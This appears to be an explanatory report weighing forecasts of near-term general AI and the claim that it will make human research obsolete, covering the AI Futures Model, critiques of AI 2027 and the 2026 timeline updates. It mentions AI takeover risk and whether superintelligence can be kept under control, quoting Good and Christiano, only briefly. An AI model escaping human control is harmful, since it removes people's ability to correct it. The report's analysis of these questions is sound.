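# Will general AI arrive within years and make human research obsolete? The arguments, the timeline evidence and the critics

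## The two claims and the terms used to state them

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people at almost all intellectual work. It has been a long-range goal of computer science since the 1950s, and for most of that time few researchers expected it soon. That changed in the 2020s, and several heads of AI companies and many researchers now expect general AI within a few years (the timing claim). Some of them also say that human research will be unnecessary once it exists (the replacement claim).

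People often make both claims together, but each rests on different evidence, and a person can accept one without the other. For example, someone might expect general AI in five years and still think people will go on doing useful research alongside it, or think machines will eventually do all research, but not for another century.

Fast progress made the subject urgent. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI systems could not reliably pass licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software from a simple prompt. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the leading systems could do both, and could answer PhD-level science questions about as well as specialists. The report, written by more than 100 experts, calls these abilities "jagged" because a system that does well on a very hard test may fail at something basic. As of December 2026, the strongest models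 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics, but their abilities are still uneven.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the two claims lead to a piece of practical advice:

1. General AI is a few years away.
2. Once it exists, it will do research better and more cheaply than people.
3. Human research will then be unnecessary.
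4. So much research is not worth starting now.

The timing claim and the replacement claim could each be true without the other. If general AI arrives in 2070, it might leave human researchers with nothing to do, but a thesis begun in 2026 would have had about four decades of use by then. If it arrives in 2029 and is about as able as a competent graduate in every subject, the timing claim would be true on some definitions. But the machines could still be worse at research than good researchers, or cost more to run on a hard problem than a professor's salary.

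"Better and cheaper" also doesn't imply "unnecessary". Machines might beat every scientist at every task, but if computing power were too scarce for them to do everything, people would still do the rest. The advice not to start now can be wrong even if all the claims before it are right, because a malaria drug trial that reports in two years may save people who would otherwise die waiting for general AI to arrive in year five. The advice can also be right if those claims are wrong, since a student who plans to label 100,000 photographs by hand should probably wait for a better tool even if general AI is far off.

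The main positions differ largely in which of these steps they reject. Defenders of the timing claim argue from trends in what AI can do and from the prospect that AI will speed up its own development. Defenders of the replacement claim follow the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Some critics think today's methods lack something general intelligence requires, so more data and computing power will not be enough. Others accept that AI will keep improving but expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, because firms, laboratories and regulators change slowly. Still others grant that machines may one day do research better than people but think human research will keep its value, since people will still want to understand things and will still have to decide what to look for.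 Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want developers to build AI that does research with people, which they consider both safer and more achievable than AI that improves itself. Because this is advice about what to build, companies could ignore it even if it is sound.

### What "obsolete" could mean

Much of the disagreement over the replacement claim comes from the word "obsolete", which people use in at least three ways.

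Human research is obsolete in the strongest sense if people can no longer improve an AI's results by working with it. Testing this requires comparing AI alone with AI and people working together. Comparing AI with people working separately cannot settle the question, because even if the AI does better, people may still catch mistakes it misses.

In a weaker sense, human research is obsolete if people can still improve the results, but by less than spending the same money on more computing would. This happened to the clerks who calculated mathematical tables by hand once electronic computers became common. Their sums were right, but hardly anyone wanted to pay for them. Whether human research is obsolete in this sense depends on prices and on who is paying. A university that employs people partly so that they learn has a reason to keep them that a drug company may not have.

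Research can also be obsolete in the sense that later work will soon overtake it, whether a person or an AI did the original. If a system built in 2029 can redo a five-year project in an afternoon, the value of starting that project now depends on how soon anyone needs the result and how long it stays useful before it is overtaken. The advice against starting research now relies only on this sense of "obsolete", whereas the replacement claim, as people usually state it, requires the strongest sense. Evidence that results go out of date quickly is therefore not evidence that people have nothing to contribute.

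### General learning algorithms and today's models

The hope for general AI draws on an older idea, the general learning algorithm, which is a single method that could learn almost any intellectual skill from data and experience. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls it the master algorithm, and told Inverse that it could discover everything people know and everything they have yet to find out, including cures for cancer. He added that there are reasons for and against the idea and that only trying will show whether it is right.

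There is an exact version of the idea, though nobody can build it. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) takes as its starting point. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

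The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments count for more, since an environment that takes ten extra bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight.

AIXI, the agent that Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gets the highest possible score on this measure by definition. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Hutter suggests that AIXI may overcome every problem of earlier methods except the computational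 ones. AIXI makes it plausible that "learning almost anything from experience" is a coherent goal, but it doesn't show whether a practical approximation exists, let alone whether one will exist by 2030.

Today's leading models are neural networks, built by a much more practical procedure. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. In the first stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more likely. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network has learned grammar, many facts, and a fair amount of whatever reasoning helps with the predictions, without anyone writing rules for tasks such as translating French or fixing a bug.

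Developers then adjust the model by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as writing code that must pass certain tests, and the algorithm changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from such later adjustments, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, rather than from size alone. Finally, developers add software that runs the model as an agent. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a program, and the software carries it out and returns the result. They repeat this until the task is done.

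The training method resembles a general learning algorithm in its range, since much the same procedure works on text, images, computer code and protein structures. But the finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Although an agent that spends a day on a problem can take notes and reread them, the underlying model does not change, whereas a student's own abilities change over a year in a laboratory. Models also need far more examples to learn from than people do.

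Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is skeptical of most claims about the limits of current methods. But in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he names these same two weaknesses, continual learning and data efficiency, as plausible obstacles. He argues that greatly enlarged versions of present systems might automate nearly all AI research without overcoming either, and that the automated researchers would then soon find what was missing. This argument holds only if systems with these weaknesses can do AI research.

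### General AI, transformative AI and the milestones

Definitions of general AI vary enough to change the argument. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with an especially serious gap in long-term memory storage. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the scores matter less than the standard. Most well-educated adults could not do original work in immunology, so an AI with a perfect score could make the timing claim true and still leave the replacement claim open.

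Legg separates the two levels in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including the invention of new scientific theories, so only this level would put scientists out of work. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

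Transformative AI is a separate idea, defined by its effects. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* gives the usual definition as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, however it works. A collection of narrow systems could qualify if it sped up chemistry and engineering enough, even if no single system was general. But general AI might transform little for years if it stayed very expensive or governments tightly restricted it.

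The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with milestones that have more precise tests. Four of these milestones matter most for this report.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
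| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI leads the best humans by twice the margin by which they lead the median professional |

The coding milestone is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a company gets 100 units of software a month from its engineers and AI together, but would get 60 from the AI alone and 50 from the engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so the Automated Coder has arrived, even though losing the engineers would reduce its output by 40 units a month.

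The same gap exists for the research milestone, which the AI Futures Project describes as making all human researchers obsolete. Its working test is whether AI researchers match people who have no AI in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. An AI could pass while people working alongside it still improved the results. The test also concerns research on AI software, where most experiments run on computers, and biology or medicine could differ. TED-AI is much closer to what would support the replacement claim, but the group's concrete test for it is the ability to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation, and that is mostly work other than research.

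### How to read a forecast

Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years, and a headline date is one number taken from that spread. The invented forecast below for the arrival of general AI assigns probability to only six years to keep the arithmetic simple. A real forecast would give some chance to every year.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
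|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 15% |
| 2029 | 25% | 40% |
| 2031 | 15% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2046 | 15% | 90% |
| 2080 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029, even though the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that general AI comes later. The median, the first year by which the chance of arrival reaches half, is 2031. The mean, the average of the years weighted by their chances, is 2038. It is so much later mostly because the forecaster puts the last 10% of the probability at 2080. Moving that 10% to 2180 would raise the mean to 2048 without changing the mode or the median. If the forecaster allows any chance that general AI never arrives, there is no finite mean.

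Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085.

Confusing these summaries has already led to misleading news reports. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used the year the group then considered most likely. Newspapers including the *Guardian* later compared that year with the output of the group's new model at median settings, and reported that the forecast had moved later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) points out that this compared an old mode with a new figure of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median for general AI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller delay than the comparison suggested, and it moved earlier again during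 2026.

Forecasts also depend on the wording of the question. The group recounts a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116, 69 years later, for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Since its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's dates have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Anyone who expects regulation to slow development would expect later dates.

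Some dates also depend heavily on a single assumption. The December 2025 model extrapolates the length of coding task that AI can complete, and one setting controls whether each doubling of that length comes faster than the last. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reports that changing this setting could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

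## The case that general AI is a few years away

People who expect general AI soon point to steady progress. For more than a decade, AI companies have trained models with more and more computing power, researchers have found methods that get more out of the same chips, and the models have kept getting better. On this view, a few more years of the same will produce models that can do the work of the people who develop AI. Those models will find better methods faster than people did and build models that are even better researchers, so progress will speed up.

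Forecasters tried simpler versions of the argument first. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and when computers would match it, which gave dates in the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, instead estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a brain, and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson, another AI forecaster, extended this method to include AI's help with AI research and got 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for how fast computing and methods have improved. But nobody knows whether a machine needs more computing than a brain or less, so the group bases its own forecast on what AI can already do and how fast that is changing.

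### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model turns the argument into a simulation of a leading AI company. Its main variable is effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. If a new training method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold without any new chips. The group runs the simulation many times with different input values and records when each milestone arrives. It acknowledges that only some of these values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

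The first stage ends when AI can do all the company's coding. The original version of the model extends METR's trend in time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, until it reaches the length an Automated Coder would need. The model also allows for growth in computing and staff to slow as chips, money and electricity run short, and for AI's own help to speed up progress. METR measures the trend, but nobody can measure the required time horizon. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

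Since August 2026 the group has given most weight to a different starting point, which is how much faster software engineers work with AI. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version. If engineers now work $u_0$ times as fast as they would without AI, the extra speed is $u_0 - 1$, and the authors assume that it doubles every $d$ months. The time until the Automated Coder arrives is then

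$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

where $u_{AC}$ is the speed-up at that milestone. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final speed-up of 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder around May 2028.

Estimates of the present speed-up differ widely. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in April 2026, and entering that number moves the date to autumn 2027. A METR study of programmers found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Entering 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030.

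A third method starts from revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and the AI Futures Project guesses how much such a company would be earning when the Automated Coder arrives. All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the group and made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods feed into the same model of how fast effective compute will grow, and an error in that model would shift all three dates together.

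The model's second stage begins once AI can write all the code. Experiments on AI use a lot of computing power, so a company with unlimited free programmers would soon have far more experiments ready than it could run. Progress would then depend on research taste, the ability to pick the right experiments. The stage lasts until AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. Its length depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how fast that taste improves, and how much the shortage of computing power slows research.

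There is much less to measure here. The authors guess that a top researcher gets about four times as much out of each experiment as a median one, and they estimate how fast AI will cross that gap from how fast it has crossed the human range on other tests. More direct evidence is starting to appear. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 chose about as well as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But many of a researcher's hardest choices are about projects that nobody can judge for a year or more.

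In the third stage, automated AI researchers build better ones. Better research taste lets them learn more from each experiment, but they find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. With Lifland's middle settings from December 2025, if only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster instead. Companies would also be adding computing power, and the results ranged from superintelligence within months to an intelligence explosion that stalled until more chips arrived. Lifland's own estimate was a 30% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 60% for under three years.

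The model simulates research on AI software, then converts ability at that research into ability at everything else, a step its developers describe as very rough. So its dates for AI that matches top experts in every field, which is what most people mean by general AI, depend on one of the model's weakest steps.

### AI 2027, titotal's critique and the December 2025 rebuild

*AI 2027* used a much cruder version of the model. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose systems become superhuman coders, then superhuman researchers and then superintelligent in 2027, with only months between stages. In June 2025 a pseudonymous forum writer called titotal criticized the forecast in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

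titotal's main target was the shape of a curve. In one of the model's main variants, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, then the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10T$$

If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether the AI can initially do one-hour tasks or only one-second tasks. With steady five-month doublings, starting from one second instead of one hour would add almost five years. So the date depended largely on the assumed acceleration and very little on AI's measured ability. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that other curves fitted at least as well but gave very different dates.

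Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged that titotal had found some real mistakes and unclear explanations, and paid a $500 bounty. But they said superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. They also argued that the time-horizon curve must speed up at some point, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a trend that doubles at a steady rate never reaches infinity.

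That is a fair reason to expect the trend to bend eventually, but it doesn't show when or how sharply. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that with a steady trend his date for the Automated Coder would move from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he assumed the faster doubling time of the previous two years, so the answer to titotal's question could still change the forecast by up to five years.

The authors still preferred an accelerating curve in the December rebuild, but users could choose a steady or slowing one. With Lifland's middle settings, the rebuild moved the forecast for the superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to how the old model handled AI's help with research before that milestone. In that model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would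 go on improving twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way.

Most of the delay in the forecast came from fixing the model. Lower estimates of future growth in computing and staff added about a year. Counting the computing that experiments need, which the old model had left out, added about another. The last year came from changed estimates of other inputs, and only about seven months of it reflected AI making slower progress on long tasks than the authors had expected.

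Newspapers mostly reported the revised forecast as AI falling behind schedule. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, for example, described a delay of about three years. Like the *Guardian*, it compared the old most likely year with the new medians. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 when *AI 2027* came out. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the original forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as other forecasters expected.

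The date in a scenario of this kind may be too early even as an estimate of the most likely year. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* pointed out that a story built by repeatedly asking what will most likely happen next tends to run too fast. Projects can overrun by a lot but can't finish before they start, so their average length is greater than their most likely length, and the overruns add up. Three stages that each most likely take three months, but take six on average, could easily have a most likely total of 15 months instead of nine.

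### The 2026 updates

The dates then moved earlier again. The table gives the authors' medians, and it changes milestone halfway down because the group did.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
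| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The main reason for the April update was that AI had got better at coding faster than the authors expected. New models had stayed on the steep trend that began in 2024, and METR's revised measurements made that trend steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Coding agents were also selling very well. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion. The August update mostly changed the methods and moved the dates only slightly.

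Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts a lot in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had just estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. The group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

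They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research and development AI has automated gave late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up pointed to mid-2028. They also looked at only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, but it was later when the simulations also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

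Most of these results start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic reports about itself, so they don't independently confirm one another. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published study because it was proprietary, so outsiders can't check how solid the estimate is. Keeping only the simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 also favors versions of the model in which AI's help matters a lot. If the real figure is nearer 1.3, the same method would give later dates. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, before they had established why their model had missed the speed-up.

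### Forecasts by Christiano and the company leaders

Paul Christiano reached a similar view by a less formal method. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique behind ChatGPT, and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but gives these forecasts in a personal capacity. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. That is a much higher bar than most definitions of general AI.

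Much of his case rests on mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) covers the second of his three Hinton Lectures, given in November 2026, in which he argued that the AI-driven advances of October had surpassed those of the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning research advanced in the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing, but said it also gets far more money and attention, since automating it is a central goal for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects progress to slow one day but sees no evidence that it will within four years.

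The comparison with mathematics is suggestive, but the scarcity of computing could matter more than Christiano allows. A computer can check a finished proof quickly and with little computing power, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and keep whatever works. Testing whether a new training method helps a very large model can take weeks on expensive chips, and nobody can run thousands of those tests at once. Christiano also doesn't claim much precision. In his lectures, set out in full in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says that no model or set of past cases can supply the probability of an AI takeover and that any figure is someone's opinion, so his one-in-three estimate is presumably an opinion too.

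The heads of the AI companies give dates between early 2027 and late 2029, but they are forecasting different things. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test, and gave it only about a 6% chance of coming true. AI has since settled famous open problems in mathematics, which fits part of Amodei's description, but no public model yet fits all of it. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further off.

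In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but added that it might fail completely. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the automated researcher as a system that can carry out large research projects on its own. OpenAI could meet the 2028 target with a system that does excellent machine learning research but is not much use to a historian or a chemist.

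Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a harder test for general AI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training one only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity. He now expects general AI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Legg forecasts an easier target, a "minimal AGI" that can do the cognitive tasks most people do. Since 2001, the AI Futures Project notes, Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In November 2026 he raised his provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The two forecasts are compatible, since minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and the system Hassabis describes in 2029.

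All these leaders have commercial reasons to sound confident, because investors fund the computing based on what it may produce. They also see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders don't. Neither fact shows whether they are right, but the AI Futures Project, which has no such product to sell, now gives dates that are just as early.

### Disagreement among people who expect rapid progress

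Some people who accept most of this argument still think the most recent forecasts are too early. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that forecasts should have moved to earlier dates and thinks it is clearly a mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027. But he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that some people now treat the possibility as their main expectation. He points out that when progress is accelerating, a small difference in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically. Assuming nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

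He also asks why METR's report changed so many minds, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about their own progress for months. Outside researchers may have been more convincing because they had less reason to exaggerate, even if they depended on Anthropic for access.

Patel was slower to reach this view. He argued for a year and a half that models learn too poorly on the job to replace most workers, and he still thinks this limits what they can do. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI that improves AI could overcome this weakness. Kokotajlo similarly argues that automated researchers would find whatever today's methods lack, and both arguments have the same gap.

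The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In a conversation with Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning. But the difference matters a good deal to someone choosing a career or a five-year project, because Kokotajlo thinks the explosion is more likely than not in that time and Erdil doesn't. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

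## The case that human research then becomes unnecessary

Even if Kokotajlo's dates are right, the claim that AI will make human research unnecessary needs its own argument. Its defenders have traditionally argued that machines will take over invention, including the invention of better machines. More recently they have added the economic argument that developers can run as many copies of a trained model as they have chips for, whereas each new scientist takes many years to train.

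### The last invention

Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which he finished in 1964 and most writers date to 1965. Part of the idea was older. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

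Good's conclusion follows mostly from his definition. A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity also far surpasses them at research, whether or not it ever builds a successor. But general AI only has to match skilled people, so his argument doesn't apply to it directly. Anyone who says that general AI will make human research unnecessary also has to explain how, and how quickly, it will go from matching people to far surpassing them.

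Good attached a condition that people often omit when they quote him, as in the version on organism.earth. In the full sentence, which the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, he requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Until people can be confident that it will be, they have at least one research problem left. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

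Domingos reached a similar conclusion in *The Master Algorithm* (2015), in which he argued that one general learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data. The book's version of Good's claim, quoted in strategy+business' *One Algorithm to Rule Them All*, is that the master algorithm is "the last thing we'll ever have to invent". In Fast Forward Labs' *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015), he said the algorithm would be a universal machine for induction, the step from observations to general rules, just as the computer is for deduction.

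The promise depends on having enough of the right data. One of Domingos's examples is a program that would design a treatment for a single patient's cancer, using the tumor's genome, the patient's medical history and a vast database of molecular biology. Little of that data existed, as strategy+business pointed out, and someone would have to run the experiments and collect the records. Domingos guessed that a few hundred key experiments would be enough to derive physics. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing the book in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015), thought it would take at least 100 times as many.

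Davis also called Domingos's arguments incoherent, because words such as "single" and "algorithm" changed meaning from one argument to the next. For example, Domingos took the uniform structure of the brain's cortex as evidence that one algorithm is enough, but he also counted a system that runs many different algorithms and combines their votes as a single algorithm. The criticism is fair, but it matters less now that one training procedure works on so many kinds of data. That is still far from deriving all knowledge.

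DeepMind made the same hope its mission. Hassabis told Fortune that he started the company in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". By 2015 its researchers had a program that learned to play Atari games without being given the rules, IBTimes UK reported.

Hassabis still sees a role for human scientists. In an interview from early 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says scientists should think of AI as a tool for the next decade or so. Human experts would still come up with the hypotheses, and AI might make those experts ten or a hundred times more efficient. Only after that might AI become more like a collaborator. He thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that AI could not yet do it. But this timeline fits badly with his October forecast of general AI within two to three years, because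 his definition of general AI includes coming up with new hypotheses. If that forecast is right, AI will be able to do this well before the decade is over.

### Research effort that developers can copy

The economic argument tries to show how AI could go from matching people to far surpassing them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that the supply of human researchers grows by about 4% a year at most. They measure AI's research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to contribute as much. On the trends of early 2025, they estimate that this number would grow about 25-fold a year once AI could do the work.

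The figure of 25 comes from two trends. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold each year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold. Running GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents. Multiplying 2.5 by 10 gives 25 times as many AI researchers each year, even if each one is no better.

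MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as growth 600 times faster than that of human research effort, comparing an increase of 2,400% a year with one of 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of roughly 80, since AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years.

They also suggest a possible starting point of 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, compared with about ten million human researchers. If AI effort grows by a factor of $g$ each year and human effort by 1.04, AI overtakes people after

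$$t = \frac{\ln(10{,}000{,}000/100{,}000)}{\ln(g/1.04)}$$

years. The result depends heavily on $g$.

| Yearly growth in AI research effort | Time until it exceeds human effort |
|---|---|
| 25-fold (the early 2025 trend) | 1 year 5 months |
| 5-fold (the cautious scenario) | 2 years 11 months |
| 2-fold | 7 years |
| 24% | 26 years |

With 25-fold growth, people would contribute only about 4% of all research effort a year after AI overtook them. But the calculation starts when the first 100,000 expert-level AI researchers exist, so it can't show when any of this will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less definite about the timing. One version of their paper calls it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers "within the coming years", while the version on their institute's website gives a timeframe of a decade or two.

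More effort doesn't produce discoveries in proportion. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and easy discoveries run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the rate of technological progress, $A$ is the current level of technology, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. They set $\lambda$ at 0.75, so that a hundred times the effort makes progress only about 30 times faster, and $\beta$ at 2.4, so that progress gets harder as technology advances.

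They then ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. Making progress ten times faster at once requires effort to rise by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. Keeping up that pace as discoveries get harder requires effort to grow by a further 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years, for a total of about 620. In their cautious scenario, AI effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, so the estimate of 620 could be much too low and there would still be enough effort. Slow experiments and scarce equipment would reduce that margin.

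*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists advantages that no number of extra people would provide. An AI researcher could spend the equivalent of a million years on an area of mathematics that is five years old, or be expert in many fields at once. Developers can also train a model specifically for science, which human brains did not evolve to do.

### Do the growth rates hold up?

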